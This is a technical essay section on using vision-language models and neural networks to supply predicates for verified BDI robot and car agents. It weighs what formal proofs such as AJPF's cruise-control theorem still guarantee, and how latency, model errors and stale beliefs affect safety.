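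Experts write the rules by hand. One might be that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding a sharp object close to a person:

unsafe ← holding(robot, X) ∧ sharp(X) ∧ close(X, person)

An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects, and a small neural network gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1. NEUPRO then combines these values by replacing "and" with multiplication, "not x" with 1 − x, and "or" with a smooth approximation of the largest value. With invented values of 0.9 for holding, 1 for sharp and 0.8 for close, a rule that requires all three gives 0.72.

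Because these operations are smooth, training can trace an error in the final judgement back to the predicates. People can therefore label each scene by whether it satisfies a rule, without labelling every predicate in every image.

This saves work, but such a label doesn't identify which condition failed. Suppose a person labels the scene above as safe because the scissors are far enough away. Training then reduces the result from 0.72. The result changes by 0.8 per unit of change in "holding" and by 0.9 per unit of change in "close", so training lowers both, although the robot is holding the scissors. Only other images, or other rules that use "holding", can correct this.

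Ye and colleagues report that NEUPRO recognised all eight test predicates more accurately than Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-VL2 4B. They tested each predicate on only five images, so one misjudged image can change a score by 20 percentage points.

They also tested safety judgements on seven tasks, such as whether the robot is pointing an object at a person. Averaging their results for the separate tasks gives these figures:

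| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| NEUPRO | 98% |
| Ordinary neural classifier, trained separately for each task | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B with the rules in its prompt | 58% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 4B | 38% |

Across all the tasks combined, NEUPRO reached 92 per cent and Qwen3.5 9B reached 55. The ordinary classifier's results suggest that much of this gap comes from NEUPRO's training on the right kind of images, which the two vision-language models lacked. The rules also let one system cover all the tasks, and they show which predicates led to a judgement.

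Some of the language models' scores reflect a tendency to give the same answer whatever the scene shows. Qwen3.5 9B evidently called almost every scene safe. It was right 96 per cent of the time when the robot held a soft object above a laptop, which is safe, but never when the robot held a hard object there, which is unsafe. For objects held near a person, it was right 4 per cent of the time when they were sharp and 96 per cent when they were blunt. Putting the rules in the prompt helped in these cases, but the model still recognised only 36 per cent of the hard objects above a laptop as dangerous.

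NEUPRO can also wrongly pass a scene as safe. If Grounding DINO doesn't detect a knife, or nobody has recorded that a scalpel is sharp, the rule has nothing to apply to.

A robot can also combine a learned judgement with a test that an engineer can read. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits an instruction into steps such as pick, place and close. The robot moves on only when a learned classifier and a fixed rule both indicate that the current step is finished. For "pick", the rule requires the gripper to be closed with its fingers still a certain distance apart, because something must then be between them. This is a threshold predicate like those in the satellites, and it doesn't depend on the camera. But it doesn't identify which object the robot has picked up, and for steps that don't involve gripping, the classifier alone determines when to move on.

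### Beliefs written as sentences

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, a BDI agent whose beliefs are English sentences. It works in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, and splits each description of its surroundings into sentences that it stores as beliefs. Unlike the systems described so far, it has no list of predicates that an engineer can read.

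Programmers write the plans in English too, with a few fixed keywords. An invented one might read:

```
IF your task is to freeze the juice
CONSIDERING you are in the kitchen
    AND the freezer is open
THEN:
put the juice in the freezer
```

The lines after CONSIDERING do the job of a guard in Gwendolen, but instead of matching symbols, NatBDI uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. It compares every condition c in a plan's context C with every belief b in the belief base B. The plan applies if each condition follows from at least one belief:

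B ⊨ C if, for every c in C, there is some b in B such that c follows from b

The belief "This room is called the kitchen" supports the condition "you are in the kitchen", even though the wording differs. But each condition has to follow from a single belief, so "two doors are open" is not supported when one belief mentions an open door to the hall and another mentions an open door to the outside.

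The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. If the agent holds 20 beliefs and the model wrongly matches an unrelated pair 1 per cent of the time, the model will match a false condition to at least one belief about 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

Ichida and colleagues ran the same plans with three inference models. In the "find" task, the agent must put a non-living thing in a container, and in "melt" it must melt a substance. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

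| Inference model | Parameters | Accuracy on a standard inference test | Find | Melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

A better inference model almost tripled the score for melting without any change to the plans. The melting figures are rough because they cover only nine variations of the task, but scores moved in the same direction in both tasks. All three models are tiny by current standards, and a modern language model would probably match sentences better.

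When no plan applies, NatBDI uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next action. In the melting task, with RoBERTa-large and all 13 plans, this policy still chose about 44 per cent of the actions but did not raise the score. A programmer can therefore learn only part of the agent's behaviour by reading the plans.

NatBDI avoids one problem of the earlier systems, which could keep outdated beliefs. ScienceWorld describes the whole current state after each action, so the agent replaces all its old beliefs. A robot whose camera covers only part of a room couldn't safely do the same.

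NatBDI has no counterpart to the 31 statements that Dennis and colleagues could list for a satellite. Its belief base can contain any sentence the environment produces, and two sentences with the same meaning may trigger different plans if the inference model gives different results for them.

### Between the sensors and a Gwendolen or Jason agent

NatBDI is the only one of these systems with a BDI agent. The household agent and SYMBOLIZER use planners, NEUPRO evaluates rules, and NS-VLA follows a fixed sequence of steps. None of the papers reports model checking an agent. The household agent's software builds plans in a way that ensures they are executable, which is a different kind of guarantee from one obtained by exhaustively searching an agent's program.

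The closest counterpart to the original abstraction engine would be a language model that turns sensor data into predicates for an agent in Gwendolen or Jason, a widely used platform for BDI agents. No finished system of this kind has been found. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, surveyed 98 papers and concluded that frameworks that connect advanced learned sensing to Jason and similar platforms are "entirely missing".

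A survey from October 2025 found just eight papers that build learned sensing into an agent. Two of them use Jason, and both are about moving a camera to improve what the agent perceives. Only one of the eight uses a language model for sensing, and its input is text from conversations with people. The survey includes agents that aren't strictly BDI, so the gap was real then, though somebody may have filled it since.

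Some work comes close. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a project brief from the University of Manchester, proposes to rebuild NatBDI in Jason, Gwendolen or a third platform called SimpleBDI, but it would again use ScienceWorld's text instead of sensor data. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando connect language models to existing Jason agents with a framework called ChatBDI, but its purpose is to let people and agents exchange messages in ordinary language.

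A perception layer can already be connected to Jason. *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems* (2024) describes one that removes all new perceptions from the agent's queue in each cycle and passes them to Esper, one of the stream-processing tools that Dennis and colleagues considered in 2016. When an Esper rule recognises a situation, the layer adds a belief to the agent's store, and that belief can trigger a plan. A vision-language model could replace the rules and add the same beliefs. It would probably take much longer to process an image than a rule takes to process a reading, so the engineer would also have to decide what the agent should believe in the meantime.

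## What carries over when a language model supplies the predicates

The published Gwendolen programs are detailed enough to work out what would change if a vision-language model did the abstraction. Much depends on which layer the model replaces, because the older layers ranged from one-line threshold rules to a trained classifier.

### How the layers compare

In this table, a stated truth condition is a written criterion, such as "fuel pressure below 1", that an engineer can use to check whether a predicate should be true of given data. A set of example pictures does not count as a stated truth condition.

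| System | How data become predicates | Can an engineer list the outputs beforehand? | Stated truth condition? | What turns decisions into commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Threshold rules and a distance function | Yes, from the code, except for generated plan names | Yes | Plans in the layer |
| Cruise control | Distance formula, speed limit, pedal sensors | Yes, four predicates | Yes | Plans in the layer |
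| Vehicle convoy | Distance thresholds and checks on radio contact | Yes | Yes for distances | The layer, with separate speed and steering controllers |
| LEGO rovers | Thresholds | Yes | Yes | A Java class |
| Sorting arm | Trained classifier | Yes, its classes | No | The layer adds the location, and the arm's controller moves the object |
| Unmanned aircraft | Hand-written labels for each scenario | Yes, the listed concerns | Partly: no limit for how likely a violation must be | Stand-ins for a route planner supply finished plans |
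| Household agent (Albinhassan and colleagues) | A vision-language model proposes facts and a fixed program accepts them | Predicates yes, objects no | No, only rules about evidence | A language model writes a plan from permitted actions |
| SYMBOLIZER (Azirar and colleagues) | A vision-language model follows solved examples | Predicates and types yes, object names no | No | Ready-made robot skills |
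| NEUPRO | Object detector and trained network | Yes | Only for the rules that combine predicates | Nothing, since it only judges scenes |
| NatBDI | An inference model compares sentences | No | No | Plans or a learned policy |

In SYMBOLIZER, object names are free text. The model might label a block "red", "red block" or "red square", and later steps must use the same name. Azirar and colleagues deliberately kept the written instructions brief, so the meaning of each predicate comes from up to ten solved examples. The household agent's fixed program does have written criteria for evidence, but the model alone judges what each view shows.

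### Cruise control with a new layer

The cruise-control agent is a good test case because it has only four shared beliefs, and the most important one has an exact definition. Suppose a vision-language model does the abstraction and the agent's program stays the same. The model receives camera images, the car's speed and the pedal positions, and it outputs any of safe, at_speed_limit, driver_accelerates and driver_brakes.

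The theorem □(**A** accelerate ⇒ **B** safe) still holds when a language model supplies the beliefs. AJPF checked the agent with all 16 combinations of the four beliefs, and any mistake the model makes still produces one of those combinations. If the model answered "safe" to every image, the car could drive into the one in front without violating the theorem. The theorem does rule out a crash caused by the agent accelerating without a belief that the gap is safe, whether to reach the speed limit or because the driver presses the pedal.

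This holds only if nothing except the four beliefs can enter. The plan for reaching the speed limit requires `can_accelerate`, which the agent normally derives by a rule, and doesn't check `safe` itself. Suppose the model is asked to describe the traffic in predicates of its own choice and outputs `can_accelerate`. The agent would then hold that belief without needing the rule, so the plan would apply and the car would accelerate even though the agent doesn't believe `safe`. The old layer couldn't cause this, because no line of its code adds `can_accelerate`.

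An engineer can restrict the language model's output to "true" or "false" in four fixed fields and have an ordinary program add and remove the agent's beliefs accordingly. The agent then receives only combinations of beliefs that AJPF has checked.

### Lists and exclusions

For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues searched the code for possible beliefs, but a neural network has no lines of code to search this way. A form with fixed fields is a good substitute, and probably more reliable than a list compiled by hand from a Java class, though it needs more care when predicates have arguments.

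If a model reports broken(thruster_x) to the satellite agent instead of broken(x), the agent's plans still accept the name because they use a variable for the thruster. But when the agent looks up which fuel line the thruster is using, it has a record for x and none for thruster_x. It therefore treats the fault as irreparable and aborts the manoeuvre, although it could have switched to the second line. To prevent this, the engineer has to restrict the names too, which is easy for three thrusters but harder for every object in a kitchen.

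The inputs that the verifiers left out to save time are a bigger problem. The proof that a satellite recovers from a fault assumes that only thruster x can break. With the old layer, this was an assumption about the hardware, that the fuel pressure in the other two thrusters stays high enough. With a vision-language model, the proof also assumes that the model never reports a working thruster as broken.

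A language model can also violate a proof's assumption that certain predicates are never true together. The Mars rover's proof assumes that its mast is never both open and closed, but a model asked about each state separately may answer yes to both. Asking a single question with "open" and "closed" as the only possible answers prevents this contradiction, though the answer can still be wrong.

The narrowed environment for cruise control excludes a driver who accelerates when the gap is unsafe. If a model wrongly withdraws the predicate `safe` while the driver is accelerating normally, the agent receives this excluded combination. A run-time monitor would detect that error, but it would miss the error if the model wrongly reported `safe`, because the resulting combination is permitted.

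### What "safe" means now

In the original system, "safe" means that the inequality Safe_ε is true, which anyone with the positions and speeds can check. When a vision-language model supplies the predicate, "safe" means whatever the model's training, instructions and examples lead it to label safe.

A single image doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a gap is safe, because the answer depends on the cars' speeds. With the brakes and half-second reaction time from the earlier example, the formula requires 29.4 m if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and 55.1 m if both are travelling at 30 m/s. A 40 m gap is therefore safe at the lower speed and unsafe at the higher one, although the two images could look the same. An engineer could give the model the speeds and the formula as text, but the model would then be doing a calculation that one line of ordinary code does exactly.

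Testing can show how often the model wrongly reports "safe", but the proof about the cars' motion requires that it never does. If one judgement in a thousand were wrong in this way, a layer that made a judgement every three seconds would average more than one such error an hour.

The 2010 definition also treats abstraction as a function, so the same data should always produce the same predicates. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may call the same image safe once and unsafe the next time. Albinhassan and colleagues avoided this during exploration by having the model always choose the most probable token. Even then, the predicates may change if a company that offers a model over the internet replaces it with a new version.

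None of this affects the theorem about acceleration, because AJPF's environment already chooses beliefs at random. It does affect testing, because a model that passed a test yesterday may fail it today. It also affects accident investigations, because replaying the recorded images may not reproduce the predicates that the agent received. The system therefore needs to record the predicates as well as the images.

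### Removing old beliefs

The published cruise-control layer removes safe as soon as the reading behind it disappears, and this removal triggers the agent's braking plan.

If a model lists only the predicates that are true of each image, a missing predicate may be false, or the model may have overlooked it. If the layer removes a belief whenever its predicate is missing, overlooking *safe* once makes the car brake on an empty motorway. If the layer keeps each belief until the model contradicts it, an oversight leaves *safe* in place while the gap closes. Having the model answer "true" or "false" for every predicate solves this, as long as the answer arrives.

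If an answer doesn't arrive within a set time limit, the layer must remove "safe" by itself. *LSRE* (2025), a paper on detecting dangerous driving situations, measured how long a vision-language model took to judge them over an internet connection. The median was 2.9 seconds, and 95 per cent of the answers arrived within 3.7 seconds. If the layer sent one image after another and used 3.7 seconds as its limit, one answer in 20 would be late, and the car would brake unnecessarily about once a minute. A longer limit would reduce this braking but let the car drive for longer on an outdated belief.

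### What the delay costs

Even a correct answer can come too late. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m for every second the model takes to answer, so the reaction time ε in the distance formula has to include the model's response time.

*DrivingBench* (2026) tested vision-language models as drivers of a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while the model worked on its next command. The median time from a model's previous request to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for Astra, 5.4 for Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically travelled about 4 m since the last image Astra received. At motorway speed, a car would travel 147 m in 4.9 seconds.

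Specialised driving models are faster. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports a delay of 717 milliseconds for Alpamayo 1.5 on a single graphics processor. *AutoMoT* (2026) reports 37 milliseconds for a system that runs slow reasoning and fast control separately. The following table uses these delays as ε, with both cars at 30 m/s and the same brakes as before.

| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance travelled | Gap that the formula requires |
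|---|---|---|---|
| Fast control in *AutoMoT* | 0.037 s | 1 m | 35 m |
| Reaction time in the earlier example | 0.5 s | 15 m | 55 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, from *FlashDrive* | 0.717 s | 22 m | 65 m |
| Model over the internet, from *LSRE* | 2.917 s | 88 m | 168 m |
| Astra, from *DrivingBench* | 4.9 s | 147 m | 273 m |

These systems do different jobs on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range. The AutoMoT figure is also too favourable here. AutoMoT updates its reasoning less often than its control, so a predicate from the reasoning part could be much older than 37 milliseconds.

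The true gaps would be larger, because ε also has to include the time the agent takes to reason and the time the brakes take to respond. The delay can double if the layer starts on a new image only when it has finished the last one. If the car in front brakes just after the camera takes an image, the braking appears only in the next image, which the model starts to process one full delay later. For the model in LSRE, ε would then be about 5.8 seconds and the required gap 326 m.

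Making the model more reliable can increase the delay. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested an extra step that extracts visual evidence and found that it generally added less than a second. Adding a full second to the 2.9 seconds above would increase the required gap by another 52 m.

If the layer waited for a slow language model the way the 2016 rules of Dennis and colleagues let it wait for a sensor, it would stop reading the pedals for several seconds. The engineer can avoid this by using separate channels for the request and the answer.

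The theorem about acceleration sets no time limit, so a slow model doesn't invalidate it. But the check also assumed that beliefs change only when the agent acts, and a model's answer can arrive at any time. This seems harmless for the basic cruise-control agent, because both plans that accelerate do so in their first step, before the agent takes in new perceptions.

The lane-changing agent is more exposed to beliefs that change mid-plan. Its overtaking plan checks safe_right, locks the plan, removes an old belief about lane changes, and then asks to move right. If an answer that removes safe_right arrives between the check and the request, the agent moves right without believing that it's safe. This could happen with any abstraction layer, but with a slow model, safe_right may also be several seconds old by the time the agent checks it.

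### When the model also writes the commands

So far the model only produces predicates. In the published system, fixed plans in the layer also translate the agent's requests into commands. For example, the request maintain_speed becomes accelerate(0). If the driver is pressing the accelerator, the request accelerate takes its value from the pedal.

If a model wrote these commands, the agent's theorem would no longer establish when the car accelerates, because the operator **A** records what the agent requested. If the agent requested maintain_speed and the model sent accelerate(1), the theorem would still be true, but the car would speed up, perhaps without the agent believing that this is safe.

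The model might also send a command that the agent never requested. The 2016 rules allow this, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the agent requested each published command, but the rules do not enforce this. When a short program writes the commands, an engineer can read the program to check that the assumption holds.

The cruise-control agent can request only three actions, so there is little reason to use a model for this step. A model would be more useful for the sorting arm, because the agent may ask it to move paper when several sheets are on the tray. A model could pick one of the numbered sheets, and fixed code could then look up its position and send the command.

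### The old layer was never verified either

One could object that this comparison makes the old layers look more reliable than they were. AJPF never checked them, and the proofs assumed that the predicate "safe" was correct. The published satellite code also contains mistakes. The translation into commands was imprecise too. When the driver isn't using the brake, the layer sends a braking command without a strength and the simulation picks one at random, although the proof about the cars' motion requires a minimum.

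However, anyone who reads the code can find these mistakes. Someone who compares the printed distance formula with the original will notice the missing term, and adding it corrects the calculation for every speed and distance. If a vision-language model overestimated the gap at dusk, reading the code would not reveal the error. An engineer would have to think to test the model on pictures taken at dusk, and further training might correct that error but introduce another.

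Thresholds are also easy to test thoroughly. An engineer can test broken(x) at pressures of 0.99, 1 and 1.01, because the code shows that the output can change only around 1. Nobody can locate the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe" camera images this way, so correct answers on a thousand test images give limited assurance about an unusual one.

The objection is much stronger for the sorting arm and the unmanned aircraft, whose predicates were never fully defined. Dennis and Fisher's group accepted such predicates years before language models could supply them.

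Replacing the arm's classifier with a vision-language model would change the proofs very little. Engineers would still have to measure how often the model misidentified objects, and they would lose the small classifier's speed and repeatable answers. But the model might recognise a glove that the old classifier would have labelled as a bolt. The output form needs an "other" field so that the model can report this, because a form with only the old classes would force the same mistake.

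In the aircraft example, a language model could label flight plans in situations nobody had prepared for, which the hard-coded planners can't do. But people wrote the original labels before the check, and nobody would review the model's labels before the agent acted on them.

### What a model can add

The best reason to use a language model is that some useful predicates can't be defined by thresholds on quantities such as distance and speed. Two invented examples for a car are "a police officer is waving us through" and "the lorry ahead is losing its load". Without a language model, the agent may have no information about the officer or the load. With one, AJPF could still prove that the agent responds properly whenever it has the relevant belief.

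Adding a predicate to a model's instructions takes one sentence, but eight more yes-or-no beliefs would increase the cruise-control agent's combinations from 16 to 4,096 in an unrestricted check. It therefore makes sense to ask the model only for predicates that the agent's plans use.

Ordinary software should still calculate the predicates it can. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot system in which hand-written tests use the objects' geometry to determine whether one object is on or under another or in the robot's hand. A separate method predicts which of these relations should hold as goals.

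In the car, software could keep calculating safe from measured distances and speeds, and the pedal sensors could keep reporting the driver's actions. The vision-language model would supply only a new predicate, clear_ahead, which means that it sees no other reason to hold back. The agent's rule would become:

```
B can_accelerate :- B safe & B clear_ahead
                    & ~B driver_accelerates & ~B driver_brakes;
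```

The plan that passes on the driver's acceleration would also need clear_ahead in its guard. AJPF would then have to check 32 combinations, and could verify that the agent accelerates only if it believes both safe and clear_ahead. A false clear_ahead couldn't override the distance formula, and if the model wrongly omitted clear_ahead, the car just wouldn't accelerate.

The car may need to brake, however, if a lorry ahead is losing its load. If the agent brakes whenever clear_ahead disappears, each false alarm could endanger the car behind, so the engineer has to weigh false alarms against the hazards the model would correctly detect.

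The wording of the predicate also matters. The agent needs clear_ahead to accelerate, so a missing answer holds the car back. If the predicate were hazard_ahead instead, a missing answer would let the car accelerate. Choosing clear_ahead doesn't help much if the model tends to report that everything is fine, as Qwen3.5 9B did in the tests of NEUPRO.

A fixed program can also check the model's proposals before they become beliefs, as in the household agent, though Albinhassan and colleagues warn that this is "not a general hallucination detector". Such checks also take time. A car that waited for three matching answers in a row from the model timed in LSRE would wait almost nine seconds and travel about 260 m at motorway speed.

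*LSRE* uses the large model only during training, to supervise a much smaller model. The small model runs in the car and takes a median of 9.44 milliseconds, well within the 50 to 100 milliseconds available in a driving system that updates 10 to 20 times a second. Freezing the small model also makes its answers repeatable, but engineers still have no written definition of the predicate, and the small model may have learned the large one's mistakes. For predicates that a threshold can express, an engineer could instead have a language model draft the rule as ordinary code, then read and test that code before the car uses it.
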